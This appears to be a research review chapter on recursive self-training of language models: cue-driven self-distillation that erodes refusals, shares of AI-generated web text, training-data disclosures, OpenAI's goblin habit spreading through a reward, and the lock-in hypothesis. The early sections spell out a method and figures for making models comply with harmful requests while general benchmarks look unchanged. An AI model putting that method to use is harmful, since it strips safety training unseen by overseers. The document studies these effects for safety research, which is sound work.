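In self-distillation, the teacher's extra context, rather than anyone's preference, pushes the model to change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that even an irrelevant cue can lead a model to comply with harmful requests, an effect they call progressive misalignment.

For a request $x$ and a cue $f$, the version with the strongest effect minimises

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,f)}\left[\sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

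The teacher writes a reply $y$ with the cue in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions for each token of that reply without seeing the cue. The bar over $\theta$ marks a copy of the current weights that the gradient step does not change. After the step, the updated student becomes the teacher. In a second, on-policy version, the student writes the reply and the two arguments of the divergence are swapped.

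Without a cue, the teacher and the student would be identical, so the loss and its gradient would be zero. Any change in the student therefore comes from the cue, and the experiment tests something other than plain copying.

The researchers trained Microsoft's Phi-4 14B and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B on the models' own replies to 20 harmful prompts, with the word "Excellent" as the cue. The original models had refused or safely answered all 20 prompts. When the teacher wrote the replies, compliance with the unsafe questions in SORRY-Bench rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. When the student wrote them, compliance reached between 47% and 57%. The cue "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%.

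Neither cue is a request for compliance, and the original models complied no more often than usual when either was in the prompt. Training with a third, control cue, "Do not help with my request", left misalignment about the same or lower.

The models did as well as before on grade-school mathematics and on a test of following instructions, so a developer who measured only general performance would have missed the change. Unlike the traits that grew under imitation, this trait did not at first come with an obvious loss of coherence, but with enough further training the models degenerated, for example by echoing the cue.

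### What makes the effect build up

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran two comparisons. In one, they fine-tuned the original models on the initial teacher's safe replies. In the other, they distilled from a teacher frozen at the original weights. Compliance fell slightly in the first and didn't rise in the second.

These comparisons make it likely that updating the teacher matters, but the frozen teacher also reused the same 20 replies, while the updated teacher wrote new ones. Having the frozen teacher write new replies each time would isolate the cause better. The comparisons also cover only harmful prompts and replies written by the teacher.

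Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of a reply's first tokens and that recursion amplifies this change. Safety training may act mainly on those tokens, because a model that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse. Consistent with this idea, the measured difference between the model and the original grew during training and was mostly in the first few tokens.

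A hypothetical example shows how a tiny change could build up. Suppose a model starts its response with an opening that tends to lead to compliance 1% of the time, and the cue raises the odds of that opening by half. A student that learns from a frozen teacher stops at about 1.5%, a change far too small to notice on a benchmark of 440 questions. But if the teacher is updated, the cue raises the odds by half again from each new level, so the student's target keeps rising. If each update multiplies the odds by 1.1, the opening's probability reaches about 95% after 80 updates.

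This hypothesis doesn't fully explain why the model moved towards compliance. The cues initially left compliance unchanged or reduced it, so repeating their visible effect wouldn't make the model comply. Perhaps they shifted probability between different ways of refusing, some of which were less stable than others. The early tokens changed most, but that doesn't explain why the change led towards compliance either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their explanation an initial one and ask for further study of which cues have this effect.

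### How far the headline figures carry

For each result, Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded models with more than 5% broken output, then picked the epoch with the highest combined misalignment score on the two safety benchmarks. They made the choice on held-out questions, and a rise from 31% to 97% is much too large to come from picking a lucky score. But the figures describe the worst usable checkpoint, so they don't show how misaligned the model would be if a developer stopped training for some other reason.

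The control cue went through the same selection, which could have made it look just as bad. The difference between the scores for the control cue and "Excellent" is therefore better evidence than the exact value of either score.

Each update also used only one prompt and one reply, after which the student became the teacher. Phi-4's 94% came after 80 updates, or four passes through the 20 prompts, and Qwen3's 97% came after 120. Phi-4's entire run used no more replies than some single cycles in Roe and colleagues' preference experiment. Its 80 updates could be counted as 80 generations, but they bear little resemblance to 80 successive models that a company trains and releases. The result is more relevant to a single long training run in which a model continually learns from its own latest output.

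SORRY-Bench counts any compliance, however mild, which may help explain why the original models had compliance rates of 26% and 31%. StrongREJECT's graded scores often changed less, and Phi-4's started at about 4%.

Larger models seemed more susceptible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Compliance fell in the smallest model but rose in the largest, by 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to a cue in their prompt, which gives the student more to learn. Smaller models also complied more often to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise. On SORRY-Bench, the 14-billion-parameter model rose by 66 points, about as much as the largest, presumably because both ended near the maximum.

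### Friendly users and ordinary questions

A fixed word after every request is artificial, so the researchers replaced it with comments from a user simulated by a frozen Qwen3 8B. The user was either an enthusiastic learner or someone who valued practical advice, and both versions were told to welcome refusals. Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% when the teacher wrote the replies and 55% when the student did.

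When the student wrote the replies, the simulated users could give only positive feedback. They praised the early refusals, but would also have praised any later unsafe replies. The experiment therefore shows that uniformly positive feedback can fail to preserve refusals. Users who objected to unsafe replies might have had a different effect.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that training on random harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in preliminary tests. But adding such prompts to the harmful ones usually didn't prevent it, and neither did training only on harmless prompts that the researchers had searched for. The table gives SORRY-Bench compliance with "Excellent" as the cue.

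| Training prompts | Phi-4, teacher writes | Phi-4, student writes | Qwen3, teacher writes | Qwen3, student writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26% | 26% | 31% | 31% |
| 15 harmful, 5 random harmless | 99% | 79% | 88% | 49% |
| 10 harmful, 10 random harmless | 94% | 98% | 84% | 48% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random harmless | 90% | 75% | 72% | 14% |
| Harmless, chosen as risky | 70% | 70% | 83% | 53% |
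| Harmless, chosen as least risky | 55% | 47% | 28% | 23% |

In the last row, even the prompts that looked least risky roughly doubled Phi-4's compliance. Random prompts would probably raise it too, so Phi-4's null result for them is hard to accept. The null result is more plausible for Qwen3, because the prompts that looked least risky lowered its compliance.

The results from the mixtures don't establish a precise relationship between dose and effect. Each figure comes from one trained model, and the learning rate and length of training varied. This may be why, when the student wrote the replies, Phi-4 complied more after training on ten harmful prompts than on fifteen.

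The risky prompts show that a dataset can weaken a model's refusals even if every question in it looks innocent. The researchers were looking for prompts with this effect, so the result doesn't establish how often it would happen by accident. The harm was milder than the compliance rates suggest. On StrongREJECT, the models trained on these prompts scored no higher than 24%, and the increase for Qwen3 wasn't statistically significant when the student wrote the replies.

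### Self-training that makes models safer

Developers also use self-distillation to strengthen refusals by giving the teacher context that encourages safe behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that Meta used a form of this in Llama 2's safety training.

Safety training often reduces a model's reasoning ability, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for a context that activates the model's existing ability to reason about safety, then trained the student on replies it wrote itself. Across two families of reasoning models and five sizes, this balanced safety and reasoning better than training on replies from an outside teacher or on replies the student had not written. The largest advantage was 8.85 points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The gains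 held against attackers who adapted their prompts to get past the model's refusals.

Fu and colleagues found that training concentrated its changes near the early tokens of a reply, which largely determine whether the model complies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the largest changes in the same part of the reply when refusals eroded. Self-distillation may therefore affect refusals most through the opening of a reply, strengthening or weakening them depending on the teacher's context.

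A student can become safer than its teacher. With a fixed teacher, *EOPSA* (2026) reports that the student's gain in safety was 137% of the teacher's for Qwen3-1.7B and 103% for Qwen3-4B. In the earlier calculation for planted traits, this corresponds to a share $r$ passing from teacher to student that is above 1. The paper attributes the result to selective training, which concentrates on the parts of a reply that matter for safety and leaves out the teacher's hesitations and quirks of style. This was a single teacher-student step, so it doesn't show whether the gain would compound over repeated rounds.

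Other attempts have had mixed results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite ThinkSafe, in which Lee and colleagues tried to improve safety using safety data that reasoning models had generated themselves, and a study by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who trained models on interactions with users and found a limited effect on alignment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether self-distillation is inherently more likely to worsen alignment than to improve it.

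Much of the disagreement between these experiments may come from their different contexts. Fu and colleagues searched for a context that would promote safety, while "Excellent" and "I like Owls" are unrelated to safety. An unrelated context still changes the model's behavior, but in a direction nobody chose. Refusals may be especially easy to damage this way if, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect, they depend heavily on the first few tokens.

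A drop in compliance can also be misleading. SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The control cue is an instruction not to help, and the low compliance rate it produces doesn't show whether the model would still answer ordinary questions. Fu and colleagues partly address this by also measuring reasoning.

The students in *EOPSA* surpassed their fixed teachers, so a developer who wants to limit unwanted growth may lose less performance by keeping the teacher fixed than by returning to the original weights in every round.

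## What deployed systems and the web show

Researchers choose every dataset in a recursive-training experiment, but developers of deployed models train partly on whatever text people have put online. The effects of recursive training outside the laboratory therefore depend partly on how much of that text is model-generated.

### How much web text comes from models

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English-language pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph on each page through a commercial detector, Pangram v3, if it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. In their own tests on text of known origin, Pangram made no mistakes on passages of more than 50 words. A rival detector, Binoculars,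 had a detection rate 11.4 percentage points lower when the AI text was embedded in a web page's code.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives a higher figure for articles, reporting that about half have been primarily AI-generated since early 2025. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran three detectors on 55,400 English-language articles and lists, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Axios also warns that people and models now write many articles together, which complicates any count.

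Generated text makes up a smaller share of the whole web than of new pages, because the web also includes old ones. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Pew Research Center ran almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, through a detector called Open Pangram. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and detector on 5.1 million pages in all languages, added a second detector, Binoculars, for English pages, and corrected for the detectors' errors.

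The correction works as follows. Suppose a detector catches a share $s$ of the pages with AI text and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. If the true share of pages with AI text is $p$, the detector flags

$$q=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

of all pages. Visokay and colleagues estimated $f$ with the help of crawls from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, and $s$ from benchmark texts of known origin. They let both rates vary with the language, and $f$ also with the kind of site and the length of the text, and then worked back to $p$.

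| Source | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English-language articles, since early 2025 | about 50% |
| Pew Research Center | All English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Only those published since ChatGPT's release | over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in all languages, August 2026 | about 24% |
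| Visokay and colleagues | Only pages entirely in English | about 33% |

The two estimates for English pages of any age differ by a factor of three, although both rely on Open Pangram. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. Pew counted pages with significant signs of AI authorship, while Visokay and colleagues also counted human text that a model had edited. A hotel description written by the owner and polished by a chatbot may therefore count in one study but not in the other. Missed pages alone are unlikely to explain the difference. In Pew's samples, the detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT. With that rate of false alarms, a flagged share of 10% would correspond to a true share of 33% only if the detector missed about seven in ten pages with AI text.

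All four groups used a Pangram detector, alone or with others, so their estimates may share its errors. Visokay and colleagues' interval for their main estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, allows for uncertainty about error rates but not for disagreement about what counts as AI text. Models have probably written or edited between a third and a half of new English-language text of the kinds these groups sampled. Their share of all the text a crawler finds is probably smaller, though this is less certain.

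Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of model-written text in the whole crawl rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then. This is compatible with Graphite's plateau, since new pages can keep raising the overall share even if the share of new pages written by models stays the same.

### Which loop the web resembles

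Developers can still download human text from before ChatGPT, because the Common Crawl Foundation has published its scans of the web as open archives since 2008. The web is therefore much closer to accumulation than to replacement. In the standard accumulation experiment, half the data are synthetic by the second generation. If about 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contain AI text, and people wrote parts of many of those pages, a developer who trained on a random sample of that crawl would be using a smaller share of synthetic text than in the experiment.

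But an archive can't contain human writing about things that hadn't happened yet. If the shop starts selling a new kind of heater in 2026, everything online about it will date from a time when models write much of the new text. The archive protects a model's knowledge of older subjects, but its knowledge of recent products, laws and disputes depends on recent pages. The same goes for attitudes, since the archive can't include people's opinions on questions nobody had asked yet.

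A developer's choice of sites also matters. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contain AI text, compared with about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The share is 27.5% on sites with the fewest important incoming links, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on those with the most. Developers who favour well-connected or institutional sites will collect less generated text, but they will lose some of the unusual human writing on personal sites.

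Dolezal and colleagues looked for changes in web content. They found that pages with AI text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. Similarity was low in both groups, however, averaging 0.07 for pages with AI text and 0.05 for other pages on a scale where identical texts score 1. The researchers found no significant evidence that factual errors had become more common or that writing styles had become more alike.

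The clearest difference was in tone. Pages with AI text had an average positive sentiment of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 for other pages. Models may write more cheerfully than people, but businesses may also use them more for advertisements, which people write cheerfully too. The high share of AI text on .com pages fits the advertising explanation. Either way, a developer who trains on new pages without adjusting the mixture will give the next model more cheerful text than before. That could push its dispositions in one direction, though later fine-tuning may offset the effect.

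In months with more AI text, pages were also more similar to each other and more positive. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between pages, because AI text became more common over most of the 33 months, and anything else that changed steadily in that time would also correlate with it.

### What developers disclose

Dolezal and colleagues expect generated web text to affect pretraining but not alignment, because developers mostly use newly generated data or data from simulated environments for the later stages of training. But newly generated data also come from a model, so a developer could still train models recursively on its own models' output even if the web contained no AI text.

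Two laws have led developers to disclose a little about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to summarise their training content, and the European Commission supplies a form for this in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California requires developers to state whether they used synthetic data generation, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *AB 2013 New California AI Law Mandates Disclosure GenAI Training Data*.

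In disclosures under California law and the EU AI Act, OpenAI acknowledges using synthetic data. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* states that the company develops its systems partly with such data. The *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists synthetic data, public data, data from partners and human-written text as parts of a text collection of more than 10 trillion tokens. The *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* contains the same list and describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety".

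These statements don't show how much of the data is synthetic. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that providers report on the EU form whether they used a source, but not how much. A developer with one generated dataset therefore ticks the same box as one who generated nearly everything, and outsiders can't judge how strongly generated data might shift a model's dispositions. Nobody audits the answers. Maynard had found completed forms for eleven models from seven providers, while Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not yet filed any. Many models that were on the market before August 2025 don't need a form until August 2027, so a missing form doesn't necessarily indicate secrecy.

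Claude's developer, Anthropic, says in a privacy notice that a written set of principles, called a constitution, guides the model's training and serves as a basis for judging outputs. A fixed text may keep the standard for selecting outputs steadier than users' changing tastes would. But the standard may still shift in practice if each new model applies the same wording with its own leanings.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

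OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing tendency of the company's models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The habit is trivial, but this is the most detailed account of one spreading across deployed models.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. While investigating, staff counted certain verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. It rose further with GPT-5.4. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

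The mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" rose because of a reward that OpenAI used to train the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with either word higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the model didn't have those instructions.

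OpenAI then describes a loop in which the reward made creature words more common in answers the model generated during training, developers reused some of those answers as fine-tuning examples, and fine-tuning on them made the words more common still. Staff found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

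This is good evidence that selection can amplify an unwanted habit, which can then end up in a later model's training data. It is weaker evidence about how much the generated examples contributed. OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have acted on GPT-5.5 directly. OpenAI does not report results from training the same model without the creature examples, which would help separate the effect of the examples from that of the reward.

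The episode also shows the limits of general filtering. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5's training text as filtered for quality and safety, but an answer that mentions a goblin can be accurate, well written and harmless, so it can pass such filters. Staff filtered out creature words and removed the reward only after they knew what to look for. Since GPT-5.5 was already in training, they also had to add an instruction to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to suppress the habit.

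Standard test questions could easily have missed the models' habit of mentioning goblins. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of testing in which the GPT models never mentioned goblins in basic single-turn chats, even when the tester asked for a creature beginning with G. The habit depended on context, like the owl preference that later models stopped expressing without a system prompt.

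A habit of agreeing too readily could spread in the same way if a reward favoured it, and it would be harder to find because no single word identifies it. In this case, users first complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a researcher who had happened to see a few mentions of goblins suggested counting them. OpenAI's account explains the mentions of creatures in detail but leaves open how much of the overfamiliarity had the same cause.

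### A loop that runs through users

Models can also influence their successors through people. If users adopt opinions from a chatbot and developers then train on those users' messages or ratings, the next model learns opinions that the previous one helped to form. According to Maynard, OpenAI and Meta report that they train on user data, while the developers of three smaller open models report that they don't.

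*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could make a set of beliefs or values dominant and persistent while the alternatives disappear. In the paper's mathematical model, one AI system and $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown number. They all make new observations each round. Each user also takes in the AI system's estimate, with its stated confidence multiplied by a trust factor $\lambda_2$, and the AI system takes in every user's estimate with a trust factor $\lambda_1$.

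The trouble is that the AI system's estimate already includes the users' earlier evidence. Users treat it as independent and so count their own evidence again. One trip from the users to the AI system and back multiplies the weight of the old evidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1,$$

that weight grows exponentially, while the total weight of everyone's own observations grows only steadily. The group becomes more and more certain of an answer that depends on the errors in its early observations, and Qiu and colleagues prove that it has no chance of converging on the truth. With 100 users and both trust factors at 0.2, each round trip makes the old evidence count four times as much.

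Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, because with 100 users it needs trust factors of only just over 0.1. But this assumes that the AI system adds up users' opinions as separate pieces of evidence. If the system averages them instead, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$, the product reduces to $\lambda_2$, and lock-in occurs only if users trust the system more than themselves. The likelihood of lock-in therefore depends on whether training on a million similar opinions makes a model a million times as confident or only teaches it what people typically think. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical model also leaves out fact-checking and other influences that could pull people back towards the truth.

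They next simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that read all their opinions and reported back a combined view. Over 200 rounds, the group converged near one end of the scale on all four topics.

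No model's weights changed in this simulation. One model played every part, so its own leanings may explain much of the result. On one topic, the group began close to the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 and ended at about 0.9. If the authority had only averaged the opinions it read, the group should have stayed near the middle. The simulation shows that such a loop can remove disagreement, but it is a poor guide to how quickly real people would change their minds or in which direction.

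### What real conversations show about that loop

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. After removing what looked like automated requests, they had about 740,000 conversations over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is high when two concepts chosen at random from the messages are far apart in the tree.

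They then examined the three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On each date, the trend in the diversity of value-laden concepts turned downwards. Other measures of diversity mostly agreed for two of the switches but were unclear for the third. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5.

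The mix of users may also change when a new version arrives, so Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between individuals, languages and dates. All six measures of diversity were lower after version updates than otherwise expected, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. The difference in the main measure narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.07$).

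A sudden change on the date of a switch makes gradual causes, such as a slow shift in the user base, less likely, but it doesn't show that a feedback loop was responsible. Any difference in the updated model, such as better programming skills, different refusals or a new tone, could have changed what people wrote. Someone who stops asking about religion because the new version gives dull answers may not have changed their beliefs.

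The full loop also requires the new version to have learned from users whom the old one influenced. Qiu and colleagues assume this, since WildChat contains conversations but not OpenAI's training data. A new version could narrow the range of topics just as much even if its developers had not trained it on any chats. The evidence is therefore stronger for an effect of model versions on users than for a cycle between them. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops".

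They recommend randomised experiments. A browser extension could alter a chatbot's answers for some people and not others, to test how models influence users. Testing the whole loop would require a developer, who could train one new version on messages from people who had used the previous model and another on messages from people who hadn't.

### Why differences between releases are hard to interpret

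Developers change their models on purpose, so a steady change in successive models' scores on the same test is not enough to show drift. If one version of an assistant refuses 95% of the requests in a test and the next refuses 85%, training on generated data may have made the model less likely to refuse, or the developer may have decided that the old version refused too many reasonable questions.

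A product decision can also make a habit appear to fade in a graph of word frequency, without any training. Goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped in mid-March 2026 because OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, but the model's weights need not have changed.

Habits are even harder to trace in published text, because counts of words and punctuation can't show whether a model inherited a habit, lost it or never had it. Pew found that a set of words typical of AI writing, such as "delve" and "testament", became more than twice as common on English-language pages between January 2023 and January 2026. Nearly all the increase came in the first year. From January 2024 to January 2026, their frequency stayed at about 26 per 10,000 words, although the share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. Newer models may use these words less, perhaps because developers trained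 them to, or people may have learned to edit them out before publishing. Em dashes, by contrast, became common mainly after mid-2024.

A model's users can also change. In WildChat, value-laden topics became more varied among users of GPT-3.5 and less varied among users of GPT-4, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other. When a developer compares real conversations from before and after a release, any differences may therefore come from the questions as well as the model.

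Similarity between models also doesn't prove that one learned from the other. Many developers use filtered text from Common Crawl, so two models may share a political slant because they learned from the same human articles. They may also become more alike because their developers hire similar reviewers or aim for the same scores on public tests. To show inheritance, researchers have to connect a pattern in one model's output to particular examples in another's training data, as OpenAI did when it searched GPT-5.5's data for goblins. To measure the effect of those examples, a developer would have to train the new model with and without them, keeping everything else the same.
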